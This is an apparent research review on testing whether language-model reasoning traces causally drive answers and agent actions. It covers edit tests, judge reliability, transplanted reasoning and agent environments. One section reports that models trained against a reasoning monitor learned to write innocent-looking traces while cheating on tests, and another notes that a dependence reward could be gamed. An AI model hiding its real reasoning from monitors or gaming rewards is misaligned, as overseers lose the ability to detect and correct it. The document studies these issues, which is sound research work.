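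In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges and found that none was reliable on all four benchmarks. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected grade to only 40% of paraphrased essays. When the researchers planted violations in 16 transcripts of agents at work, the judges classified 11 to 14 of them correctly. The samples are small (ten essays per test), and grading is a different task from judging equivalence, but a judge that changes its grade after a paraphrase has reacted to wording.

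The effect of such errors on an edit test is easy to work out. Suppose that a judge wrongly separates a share f of the pairs that mean the same, and wrongly merges a share m of the pairs that differ. If the true rate of disagreement is d, then

measured disagreement = d × (1 − m) + (1 − d) × f

If f and m are both 8%, and the true disagreement is 10% between reruns and 40% after the edit, the measured rates will be 16.4% and 41.6%. The measured excess is then 25.2 points instead of 30, so the errors make the effect look smaller but do not create one. Without a rerun baseline, however, a model whose answers never changed in meaning would seem to change them in 8% of runs.

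This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions. If the edit makes the answers longer or more hesitant, the judge may mark equivalent answers as different more often, and the calculated excess will be too large. Researchers can check for this by having people label a sample of pairs from each condition.

Another check is to have the judge compare a text with itself. Aksoy and colleagues tried prompting Gemma 4 to break each passage into short factual statements, then used a program to measure the overlap. Identical passages scored only 58 out of 100 on average, because the model extracted different statements each time.

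### Project Ariadne

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, used a model judge to test how much an agent's answers depend on its reasoning. The agent was based on GPT-4o. The experiment replaced its first reasoning step with one that reversed the logic, and the agent continued from there to a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then scored the similarity S between the original answer a and the new answer a*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Khanzadeh defined

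faithfulness = 1 − S(a, a*)

and counted a violation when the similarity was above a threshold even though the edit was strong enough that the answer should have changed.

| Questions | Average faithfulness | Average similarity | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause climate change, but the final answer still had a similarity of 0.97 to the original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the written reasoning is for show and knowledge stored in the model determines the answer.

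That conclusion is too strong, because the score counts an agent as unfaithful when it corrects the edit. Khanzadeh reports that in later steps the agent often identified the contradiction and went back to its original answer. An agent that does this has used the edited text, if only to reject it. Editing the first step also leaves the agent the most steps in which to correct it.

The experiment has no rerun baseline either. This probably matters little for the factual questions, where the answers hardly changed even after the edit. In mathematics, the average similarity was only 0.67, and some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs, so the comparison between mathematics and the other subjects is less certain than it appears in the table.

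The sample size is unclear. The paper describes a dataset of 500 queries, but its discussion and conclusion refer to 30 audited traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. Thirty traces are too few to produce the three rates in the table, which require at least 40 in total, because a rate that rounds to 96% needs at least 23 traces, one that rounds to 92% needs at least 12, and one that rounds to 20% needs at least 5. Khanzadeh also gives no values for the similarity threshold or the required strength of the edit, so readers cannot recompute the violations from the scores.

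The paper calls the system an agent but describes no tools or environment. The experiment is closer to an edit test on question answering. Its results fit the earlier finding that models depend less on their reasoning when they already know the answer.

### RFEval

RFEval, the benchmark by Han and colleagues, extracts stances instead of scoring similarity. A stance is the answer, from a fixed list, that a piece of text supports. The researchers divide each output into reasoning, an optional explanation, and a final answer. They call an output consistent if each part keeps the stance of the text before it or openly identifies what was wrong with that text.

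They then start the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer and let it continue. A case counts as faithful if all three of these conditions hold:

- The original output is consistent.
- The new output is consistent, including the step from the flawed argument to the model's own continuation.
- The stance of the new reasoning differs from that of the original reasoning, or the new answer differs from the original answer.

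The score covers only cases where the flawed argument contradicts the model's original reasoning, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be ambiguous. The table gives the averages for the twelve models.

| Task | Items | Form of the answer | Eligible cases | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 861 | Program | 63% | 24.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,029 | Exact answer or option | 87% | 28.1% |
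| Logic | 1,107 | True or false | 74% | 58.3% |
| Table reasoning | 939 | True or false | 75% | 57.9% |
| Understanding a passage | 1,093 | Option | 91% | 51.7% |
| Legal decisions | 1,082 | Option | 75% | 70.2% |
| Paper review | 1,075 | True or false | 47% | 58.0% |

Overall, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. Faithfulness ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and larger models were not always more faithful. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other.

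In RFEval, only the programs and some of the mathematics answers are free-form. Even in paper review, the model just has to decide whether a paper is acceptable. RFEval shows how to extract a stance from free-form reasoning, but it does not test whether two essays or letters mean the same thing.

Like Project Ariadne, RFEval can count a response as unfaithful even when the model openly corrects the inserted argument. Suppose a model first reasons its way to answer A, and the inserted argument supports B. The model explains the flaw in that argument and answers A again. The new output is consistent, but neither stance has changed from the original run, so the third condition fails. Inconsistency in the new output was the most common failure, so such cases are not the main reason for the low scores.

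The stance extractor, OpenAI's o3, agreed well with people, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false labels) of 0.952 in a check of 1,035 decisions. But one case can require six stances, three for each output. If each is right 95.2% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right in only about 74% of cases. Not every error would change the result, but a single wrong stance can make a consistent output look inconsistent.

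### Mutual information without labeled answers

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) measures the link between a trace and an output using the conditional mutual information I(O; Z | X). This is how much, on average, knowing the trace Z helps someone who already knows the prompt X to predict the output O. The method doesn't require editing the trace, labeling the answer or deciding which outputs are equivalent.

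To estimate it, they sample 16 traces for the same prompt, each with its output. For prompt x, output o and its own trace z, the estimate is

log p(o | x, z) − log [(1/16) × the sum, over all 16 traces z(k), of p(o | x, z(k))]

In an invented example with four traces instead of 16, the output "the dose is 5 mg" has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the estimate is log(0.8 / 0.3) = 0.98. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the estimate would be 0.

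The calculation in effect swaps in complete traces that the model wrote for the same prompt, so the replacements are on-policy. It requires access to the model's probabilities. With 16 traces, the estimate cannot exceed log 16, or about 2.77, and on average it understates the true mutual information.

Anwar and colleagues used this estimate as a training reward. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on tasks that the models could pass by cheating, for instance by writing a program that handles only the visible tests. When they also rewarded traces that looked honest to a monitoring model, the trained models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and then cheat. Mutual information and the monitor's accuracy fell together. Adding mutual information to the reward kept the monitor's accuracy high on the programming and mathematics tasks. On a third task, translating mathematical statements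 into the formal language Lean, it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

High mutual information still does not guarantee that a monitor can detect cheating. Let Y be the property that the monitor looks for. Anwar and colleagues show that

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

gain in accuracy from reading the trace ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Only the first term on the right of the first equation helps the monitor. A trace could determine exactly which dose a letter recommends without revealing whether the letter cites a fake study. If I(Y; Z | X) is 0.02, even an ideal monitor gains at most 20 percentage points from reading the trace.

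Mutual information can also be positive when the trace only repeats the output or justifies an answer the model had already chosen. To see whether a model would exploit this, Anwar and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with the same reward on difficult science questions. When they told the model in the prompt that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable, 55% of traces stated the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under the standard prompt. The mutual information estimate rose from 0.051 to 0.064. They consider this difference unimportant and found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of traces.

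The measure can also miss dependence. Suppose a model needs a long calculation to find a dose, and all 16 traces contain the correct calculation and lead to the same one-word answer. The answer is then about equally likely after every trace, so the estimate is close to 0, even though the model would fail without the calculation. Anwar and colleagues state that a trace the model needs for a task must have positive mutual information with the output, but this is true only if the output varies between runs. Cutting the trace short would reveal the dependence in this case.

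A likelihood measure also does not show what the model would write instead. If the probability of "5 mg" falls after an edit, the model may now be more likely to write "50 mg", "4 mg" or "five milligrams". To find out which, the experimenter has to sample new outputs and compare their meanings.

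## A single action inside an agent's run

An agent's next action is usually easier to compare than an essay or a letter, because the agent can use only the tools that its developers provide. An experimenter can stop a run at one decision, keep everything the model has read so far (the task, its earlier actions and their results), edit only the reasoning just before the next action, and record which action the model takes. The test ends at that action, so later steps cannot hide or undo the effect of the edit. Sampling the action again after the original reasoning gives the rerun baseline.

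The set of outcomes can then be as small as in a multiple-choice question. *Why2Speak* records only whether the model acts or abstains, and the blackmail decisions in *Thought Branches* fall into six categories. But many agents can use a shell, which runs any command the model types, so the number of possible actions is practically unlimited and the experimenter has to decide which ones count as the same.

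### When two actions count as the same

Two actions can match in the tool they use, in the arguments they pass to it, or in their effect on the environment. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent is cleaning up a folder called `logs`, which contains only the file `app.log`. It might run one of these shell commands:

- `rm logs/app.log` deletes the file.
- `find logs -name "*.log" -delete` deletes every file in the folder whose name ends in ".log".
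- `cat logs/app.log` displays the file.

All three commands use the same tool with different arguments. The first two have the same effect, since either one leaves the folder empty. The table shows how often the agent runs each command after its original reasoning and after two different edits.

| Command | Original reasoning | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm` | 80% | 10% | 10% |
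| `find` with `-delete` | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| `cat` | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If the experimenter compares tools, the total variation distance from the original is 0 for both edits. If they compare arguments, it is 0.70 for both. Only comparing effects distinguishes the edits. The distance is then 0 for the first edit, which changed how the agent deletes the file, and 0.70 for the second, which changed whether it deletes the file.

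Whether two commands have the same effect depends on the environment. If the folder also contained `error.log`, the `find` command would delete both files and `rm` only one. The experimenter therefore has to run each command on a copy of the same saved state, then compare both the resulting states and the text the commands return. Without the returned text, displaying a file and listing a folder would count as the same action because neither changes anything, even though the agent reads different text.

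Comparing tools gives more information for some agents than for others. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code around the model in 13 open-source coding agents and found that the number of tools the model can call ranges from 0 to 37. If the only tool is a shell, every action uses the same tool. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) avoided this problem by sorting actions by purpose into eight categories, such as searching, running tests and generating a fix. About 8% of actions fitted none of these categories.

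A small difference in a tool call's arguments can matter when the action is consequential. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge. If it refunds charge C1 instead of C2, it uses the same tool, and perhaps the same amount, but refunds the wrong charge. The paper's benchmark, SafeActBench, uses a program to check the tool, the target, the arguments and the resulting state.

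Somov and colleagues also measured dependence at the arguments of a tool call. In their main experiment, models often failed to update a decision after an edit to the record it should follow from. Most of these failures disappeared when the model instead passed the record to an external tool that worked out the decision. But copying a record such as a checklist into a tool call is much easier than adding up its marks, and it gives the model little opportunity to reach a decision some other way. Dependence measured at the arguments may therefore be much higher than dependence measured at a decision the model has to work out itself.

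### How much the action varies without an edit

The same reasoning can lead to different actions. Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, using a model that answers questions about images and can run Python code, search the web or zoom in on part of an image. They took failed attempts, kept the reasoning up to the first tool call fixed, and sampled 16 continuations from that point. Another language model grouped the tool calls by intent. On average, the 16 calls fell into 2.9 to 3.4 groups, depending on the tool. For about 30% of the reasoning prefixes, all 16 calls fell into one group.

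The rerun baseline depends on the sizes of the groups as well as their number. If 16 calls split into groups of 14, 1 and 1, two calls chosen at random differ in intent 24% of the time. If the groups are 6, 5 and 5, they differ 71% of the time. Kang and colleagues sampled only from failed runs, and the baseline may be lower in successful ones.

This variation does not show that the action is independent of the reasoning, because different reasoning might have produced different groups, or the same groups in other proportions. Testing this requires changing the reasoning and drawing a second set of samples.

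### Reasoning transplanted from another decision

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tested the open model gpt-oss-20b as an agent in a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, the prompt showed the whole maze and whether the model held the key, but no earlier moves. The model reasoned and then chose left, right, up or down. To measure its preference partway through its reasoning, the researchers forced an answer and read the probability of each move.

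The transplant test combined the prompt from one decision, A, with roughly the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning from another decision, B, in which the model had chosen a different move. It used 396 of these mismatched pairs and 396 controls in which the prompt and the reasoning led to the same move.

At all three cuts, the model followed the transplanted reasoning more than the maze in its prompt. It gave B's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and A's move 0.13 to 0.17. At the 90% cut, the move from the reasoning was the most likely one in 68.9% of mismatched pairs and 98.5% of controls, so the prompt still had some influence. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the move in only 5.8% of cases.

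The result for the earliest cut is harder to interpret. In ordinary runs, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of only 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning. Yet transplanting the first tenth of B's reasoning gave B's move a probability of about 0.6 or more. The model's default preferences could explain some of this. In decisions that ended in "right", that move already had a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, compared with 0.14 for "up" or "down" in decisions that ended in those moves. If B's move was often "right", some of its probability would have come from this preference rather than from the transplanted reasoning. Measuring the probability of B's move under A's prompt alone would show how much the reasoning added.

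All these rates come from forced answers, and the model might follow the transplanted reasoning less often if it could continue and correct it.

In a second experiment, Okcu and colleagues added one sentence to 240 partial traces, saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. They analysed the 201 cases in which the model eventually made a different move without the added sentence. With the sentence added, the model always switched to the suggested move when the probability of its eventual move was below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the model's preferred move in 9.6% of cases, so disruption explains only a small part of the effect. But the added sentence names a move just before the model has to name one, so the model may simply have repeated it.

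Changes to the model's internal state had less influence than changes to the text. The researchers replaced the internal state at up to the last 12 tokens of reasoning with the state from a trace that favoured another move. This changed the move in 25.0% of cases, but to the intended move in only 20.8%. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) likewise counts a change only when the new answer is the one the intervention implies, which excludes changes caused by disruption.

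The gap in the study's title is a different measure:

belief–action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move the model made

An action's expected value is averaged over the states the agent might be in, which are estimated from the model's internal activity. The values are inferred from the model's choices. In the paper's example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

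The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. This suggests that reasoning brings the move closer to the best one by the model's own estimates, but those estimates are rough. The researchers fitted them separately to the moves made with and without reasoning, and on new positions they predicted only 29% of moves made without reasoning and 45% of those made after it. Some of the reduction in the gap may therefore come from a better fit, and the transplant is stronger evidence that the text affects the action.

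### The text after the preferred move settles

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the most likely move through 1,276 decisions, measuring it at up to 80 points in each trace. They defined the commitment point as the earliest measurement after which that move never changes. If the most likely moves at ten evenly spaced points were up, right, up and then right seven times, the commitment point would be the fourth.

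The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace, which left a median of 524 tokens. By definition, forcing an answer at any measured point after commitment gives the same move. In that sense, the model could have selected its action without the rest of the text. But there are several reasons not to assume that the remaining half has no function.

The commitment point can be identified only in hindsight. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was still an 8.9% chance that the preference would change. The move's probability stayed above 0.8 from a median of 65% of the way through the trace. Between the commitment point and that point, the text may have been strengthening a weak preference.

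The content of the reasoning also changed after commitment. The researchers had a language model classify the sentences in 1,004 of the decisions. The share of sentences that described the maze fell from 68% before commitment to 29% after it, while the share that worked on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. Both changes were larger than ordinary progress through a trace would explain. Only 12% of the sentences after commitment stated a conclusion. Words related to checking became almost four times as frequent, but the classifier was too unreliable on checking sentences to estimate their share well.

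A check that finds no error leaves the move unchanged, but it might have changed the move if it had found one. The added-sentence experiment supports this, since one sentence could often reverse even a very strong preference. To test it directly, an experimenter could corrupt a check after the commitment point, let the model continue, and compare the result with that of a harmless edit at the same place.

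A reader could not easily have told from the text when the model committed to a move. In 753 decisions, the researchers found a sentence where the model explicitly chose its eventual move. In all but one of these, its measured preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

### Resisting a wrong rationale

Following changed reasoning has so far counted as a sign of dependence, but in a working agent it can also be a weakness. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two possible actions, one from an expert and one from the untrained model. The training mainly rewarded choosing the expert's action and did not grade the reasoning.

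The researchers tested Qwen3-8B before and after this training on 400 new pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The model chose between the two actions after reasoning on its own, without reasoning, or after the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale as if the model had written it. In the last case, the model could write only its final choice.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
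|---|---|---|
| Correct after its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after the wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Training reduced the rate at which the agent followed the wrong rationale from 81.75% to 28.25%. This makes the agent more robust, because a mistake in its reasoning is less likely to lead to a mistaken action. But an edit test that equates following the text with depending on it would count this improvement as a loss of dependence.

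Removing the reasoning gives the opposite result, that training slightly increased dependence. Without its own reasoning, the trained model lost 5.75 percentage points of accuracy (23 of the 400 pairs), while the original model gained 1.25 points. The two tests can give different results because removal measures how much the model benefits from its own reasoning, while the other test measures how readily it accepts someone else's.

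The drop in the follow rate also overstates how resistant the model became. After the wrong rationale, 21% of the trained model's outputs matched neither the expert's action nor the suggested alternative, up from 16% for the original model. Compared with choosing without reasoning, the wrong rationale lowered accuracy by 44 points before training and 30 points after. The 44-point drop eliminated nearly all of the original model's 46.25% accuracy, but the trained model's 30-point drop is still large.

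The trained model may resist a wrong rationale because it detects the error, or because it can already choose the right action without the text and makes little use of it. The second explanation would fit Jia and Mu's finding that errors in the reasoning have less effect on easier problems. With no reasoning, the trained model failed to choose the expert's action on 77 pairs. Inserting correct rationales for those pairs could help separate the two explanations, because this would improve the choices of a model that follows only sound reasoning but not those of a model that ignores the text.

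In tests by Somov and colleagues, models followed edits that introduced an error into a correct record more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. The wrong records came from cases where the model had already failed, so those cases may have been harder.

It is also possible to train for dependence directly. In *Why2Speak*, one version of the training reward is

reward = 1 + 0.3 × dep if the decision is correct, and 0 otherwise

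where dep is 1 if the decision after the complete reasoning differs from the decision after truncated reasoning, and 0 if it does not. A correct decision therefore earns more when the model would have decided differently partway through. A model could exploit this by making the wrong decision whenever its reasoning stops early. A high score on that edit test would then reflect the training reward and not a real need to reason.

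### Withholding evidence from the agent

Researchers can also study an action by changing the information the agent can find. For SafeActBench, Lin and colleagues selected 43 cases in which the agent should take exactly one consequential action after investigating. They made one decisive record unavailable, kept the task and tools the same, and tested three agents based on DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models.

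Withholding the record lowered the probability of acting by 37 to 45 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the affected tool at some point, so they had usually at least tried to look up the record. In 22 of the cases, the researchers also altered the record so that it ruled out the action, and this lowered the probability by 55 to 70 points.

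The agents acted even less often when the requester said that the missing record had been checked and was satisfactory. They acted in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, compared with 23, 20 and 23 when the record was merely missing. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents respond more to a conflicting claim than to missing evidence.

These results show that the evidence affects the action, but not whether it does so through the written reasoning. An agent might act on what it wrote about a record, or it might act on the record directly and write a matching explanation. The agents could also investigate differently once the record was missing, so the test covers a whole episode rather than a single decision with everything else held fixed. Lin and colleagues state that their analysis captures observable support for an action, not what the model internally relied on.

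For a more specific test, the experimenter could freeze the run after the agent has read the record and reasoned about it, then either delete the record and keep the reasoning, or keep the record and change the reasoning. If only changing the reasoning alters the action, the record probably affects the action through the written reasoning.

### Agreement between thoughts and actions

Some studies check whether each action matches the thought before it, without changing anything in the run. Bouzenia and Pradel did this for three agents that fix software bugs, covering 120 runs and 2,822 steps. They read the logs and labelled each thought and the action that followed it as aligned or misaligned. For example, a thought about inspecting where a function is used, followed by a search for that function, counts as aligned.

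Misalignment was rare, but more common in failed runs:

| Agent | Misaligned steps in successful runs | Misaligned steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 4.8% |

One misaligned step can waste many later steps. In one run, RepairAgent found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. It had the correct patch by step 6, but it kept working until step 38 because of the confusion.

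For RepairAgent, 12 of 30 failed runs and 1 of 10 successful runs contained a misaligned step. Length could account for part of this difference, because failed runs averaged 40 steps and successful ones 22. If every step had the same 1.4% chance of misalignment, about 43% of 40-step runs and 27% of 22-step runs would contain at least one misaligned step. Bouzenia and Pradel state that their analysis does not establish causes.

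Even perfect agreement between thoughts and actions would not show that the thoughts cause the actions. The model might have chosen the search before writing the thought, or the previous result might have determined both. The thoughts in these logs often state the next action, so agreement is almost guaranteed whichever came first. A misaligned step is more informative because it shows that the action did not follow the stated plan, but it could be an exception in an agent that usually follows its thoughts.

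Labels for whether a result influenced the next action have the same limitation. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 6.5% of results had no apparent influence on the next action, compared with 0.9% in successful runs. Readers of the logs judged influence by whether the action seemed to use the result, whereas Lin and colleagues removed a record and measured what changed. An experimenter could test thoughts the same way by pausing a run after a thought about one function, replacing that thought with one about another function, and checking whether the agent's search changes to match.

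## Whole agent runs

A test of one action measures only the immediate effect of an edit to the agent's reasoning. In a full run, the agent then acts, reads the results and reasons again, so the effect can grow, disappear, or first appear many steps later.

### How edited and unedited runs diverge

Suppose an experimenter edits a coding agent's reasoning at step 5, and the agent opens a different file as a result. From step 6 on, the edited and original runs have different text in the context and perhaps different files on disk. Comparing the two runs at step 20 then reveals little about the edit, because the agent faces a different decision in each.

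Unedited runs diverge too. If two runs with identical histories take the same next action 90% of the time, only 35% of pairs will still match after 10 steps, and 1.5% after 40. A step-by-step comparison would therefore show differences almost everywhere, with or without an edit.

The experimenter can instead apply one outcome map to complete runs. This measures the total effect of the edit, including everything that follows from the first changed action. Restoring a saved state and recording only the next action measures the edit's direct effect on that decision. The two effects can differ greatly, since one early changed action may redirect the whole run.

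How long an edit can affect a run also depends on whether the agent's software keeps earlier reasoning in the prompt. By default, the software that formats prompts for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models removes earlier reasoning after each turn, as Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) explain in *Computation, Not Memory*. An edit at step 5 can then affect step 6 only through the command and any visible reply from step 5. If both are unchanged, any later difference must come from sampling. If the software keeps the reasoning, the agent rereads the edited text at every later step and may act on it or correct it long after the edit.

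The environment can also correct the agent. A coding agent whose edited reasoning contains a false claim may run the tests, see them fail and fix the program. It would then succeed just as in an unedited run, although the edit added several steps. Because final success can hide such effects, an experimenter should also record measures such as the number of steps, the files changed and any forbidden actions.

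### The cost of resampling every step

Resampling from each point, as Bogdan and colleagues did for sentences, becomes expensive in a long run because the agent has to finish the run every time. For a 40-step run with 20 rollouts per step, the agent completes 40 steps in each rollout from step 1, 39 in each rollout from step 2, and so on:

agent steps = 20 × (40 + 39 + … + 1) = 20 × 820 = 16,400

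The rollouts from step 9 keep the original step 8, so they also serve as the baseline for step 8. But the number of agent steps needed grows with the square of the run's length, and an 80-step run would need 64,800.

Twenty rollouts also give only a rough estimate. If the agent succeeds about half the time, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points takes 200 rollouts per step, or 164,000 agent steps for the 40-step run.

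Stopping each rollout after three steps would reduce the original total to 2,340 agent steps, but would miss later effects. Testing only steps 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, and letting every rollout finish, would take 2,400 agent steps. Either way, the experimenter needs an environment that can be restored to its exact state at each tested step, which is easy for a simulated folder but hard for a live website.

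### A task that requires tracking a changing state

Mouseli and Moayedi built a small environment of this kind. It contains three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns.

The first message gives the starting state of every lock. Three times in an episode, following commands two, four and six, a background job picks a file at random and switches its lock. The agent learns which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can work this out from the history, which always stays in the prompt, or use a turn to check the file.

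A command to move a locked file fails and leaves the file where it was, so the final arrangement of files would not reveal the attempt. The main outcome is therefore the violation rate:

violation rate = attempts on locked files / all attempts to move or delete a file that would have worked if the file were unlocked

The researchers separated two ways that reasoning could help. Generating reasoning gives the model extra computation before an action, and retaining it gives the model notes to consult later. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can both run with reasoning on or off, and varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt. They ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B. To succeed, the agent had to meet all the goals without touching a locked file or deleting anything.

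| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B: violations | Qwen3-8B: success | Qwen3.5-9B: violations | Qwen3.5-9B: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 44% | 15.2% | 35% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 53% |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3% | 74% | 3.7% | 53% |
| Yes | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 76% | 3.4% | 65% |

Generating reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points (first row versus second). Retaining that reasoning changed the rate by 0.5 points (second row versus last), which is small enough to be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the two effects were 10.4 and 1.4 points. Generating reasoning also lowered the violation rate in four other Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

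For Qwen3.5-9B, the effect of keeping the earlier reasoning depended on the outcome measured. It hardly changed the violation rate but raised task success from 53% to 65%, because the agent locked the report more often.

Even Qwen3-8B, for which retention had a small effect, probably used its earlier reasoning when it was available and repeated the work when it was not. It wrote about 3,600 characters per turn with that reasoning in the prompt, compared with about 8,300 without it. In episodes of sixteen turns with seven lock changes, repeating the work was no longer enough, and retaining all the reasoning lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

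### Notes that go out of date

Retained notes also helped agents that could not reason before acting. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved decisions per model and had the model issue the next command immediately. Keeping all earlier text lowered violations from 21 to 5 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 5 for Qwen3.5-9B, partly because the agents became more cautious. Qwen3.5-9B tried to move or delete a file 95 times without the notes and 29 times with them.

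Notes can mislead an agent when the state changes after it writes them. To test this, the researchers chose 75 points per model where an earlier reply correctly stated that a file was unlocked. They then announced that the background job had switched its lock, which made the note wrong. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases when it could see its notes, and in 10 when it could not.

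They also chose 75 points where the note said "locked" and the announcement meant that the file was now unlocked. For both kinds together, they measured how far the agent's moves followed the change:

update sensitivity = average of (moves without the announcement − moves with it) for files that become locked, and the reverse for files that become unlocked

Here a move counts as 1 and anything else as 0, so an agent that always responded correctly would score 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 with its notes but no new reasoning, and 0.33 with new reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Reasoning just before acting made the agents more responsive to new events, but they were still far from reliable. Even after reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases.

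In all 21 of those cases, the same file had already switched at least once before. Numbering the announcements halved the errors, from 26 to 13, which suggests that the model had confused one announcement with another. (The unnumbered version gave 26 errors in this second session and 21 in the first, so a difference of a few cases can arise without any edit.)

### Controls for extra text and correct information

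Reasoning might help simply because it gives the model more computation, or because it puts the current state of the locks into words. The researchers tested both possibilities on another 400 saved prompts per model by varying the text just before the next command. The table gives violations out of attempts.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
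| The same number of dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| A correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots did not clearly lower the rate, so extra length alone does not explain the benefit. Reasoning from another episode did not help either, even though it was fluent and on topic.

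Whether the state table helped Qwen3-8B depends on whether violations are counted per attempt or in total. The table lowered violations per attempt from 49% to 32%, but the total rose from 21 to 32. The model had mostly stopped checking files and started moving them, including some that the table listed as locked. An experimenter who reported only the rate per attempt would count this as an improvement.

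Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that reasoning works out the state and also connects it to what the agent may do. The result supports this, but the model did not write the table, and it may give less weight to inserted text than to its own.

### Reasoning written for a different history

The strongest evidence that the content of the reasoning matters comes from an experiment that swapped reasoning between two versions of a prompt. The versions differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start. The researchers had the model reason about each version, then gave it one version with the reasoning written for the other and recorded its next command.

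Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after its own reasoning, but it did in 43 of 114 pairs after reasoning written for the unlocked version. This is close to the 45 pairs in which it moved the file when the file really was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after reasoning written for the unlocked version, and in none after its own. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history altered whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs.

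When the researchers reran the combinations in which history and reasoning matched, they reproduced the saved results in every pair, so random variation between runs cannot explain this result.

In a smaller edit to the same traces, the researchers reversed only the explicit statements about the file's lock, such as "beta.log is locked". This changed whether the model moved the file in only one pair. One edited trace listed a file as unlocked but still warned against touching it, and the agent left the file alone. The command probably followed the plan, which the model had written before the edit. An experimenter who changed only the stated fact would have found almost no dependence, even though the traces strongly influenced the action.

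### The exception after a lock change

The researchers repeated the transplant with files whose lock had switched once since the start, so the model had to infer the current state. The table shows how many times the model moved the file, out of 122 pairs for Qwen3-8B and 303 for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, file now locked | Qwen3-8B, file now unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file now unlocked |
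|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

Without reasoning, both models tended to act on the outdated value and move the file that was now locked. Qwen3-8B tended to avoid this error when it used its own reasoning, and to make it again when given transplanted reasoning.

Qwen3.5-9B was the exception. Its own reasoning reduced moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 but did not increase moves of the unlocked file, and the transplant changed little. This does not show that Qwen3.5-9B ignored the text, because a transplant can reveal dependence only if the two traces lead to different actions, and here both rarely led to a move. Whichever history it saw, the model moved the file in 12 pairs with the reasoning written for the unlocked version and in 7 with the reasoning written for the locked version. On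 comparable pairs with no lock change, where the reasoning more often ended in a decision to move the file, the transplant made the same model move the locked file in 155 of 303 pairs.

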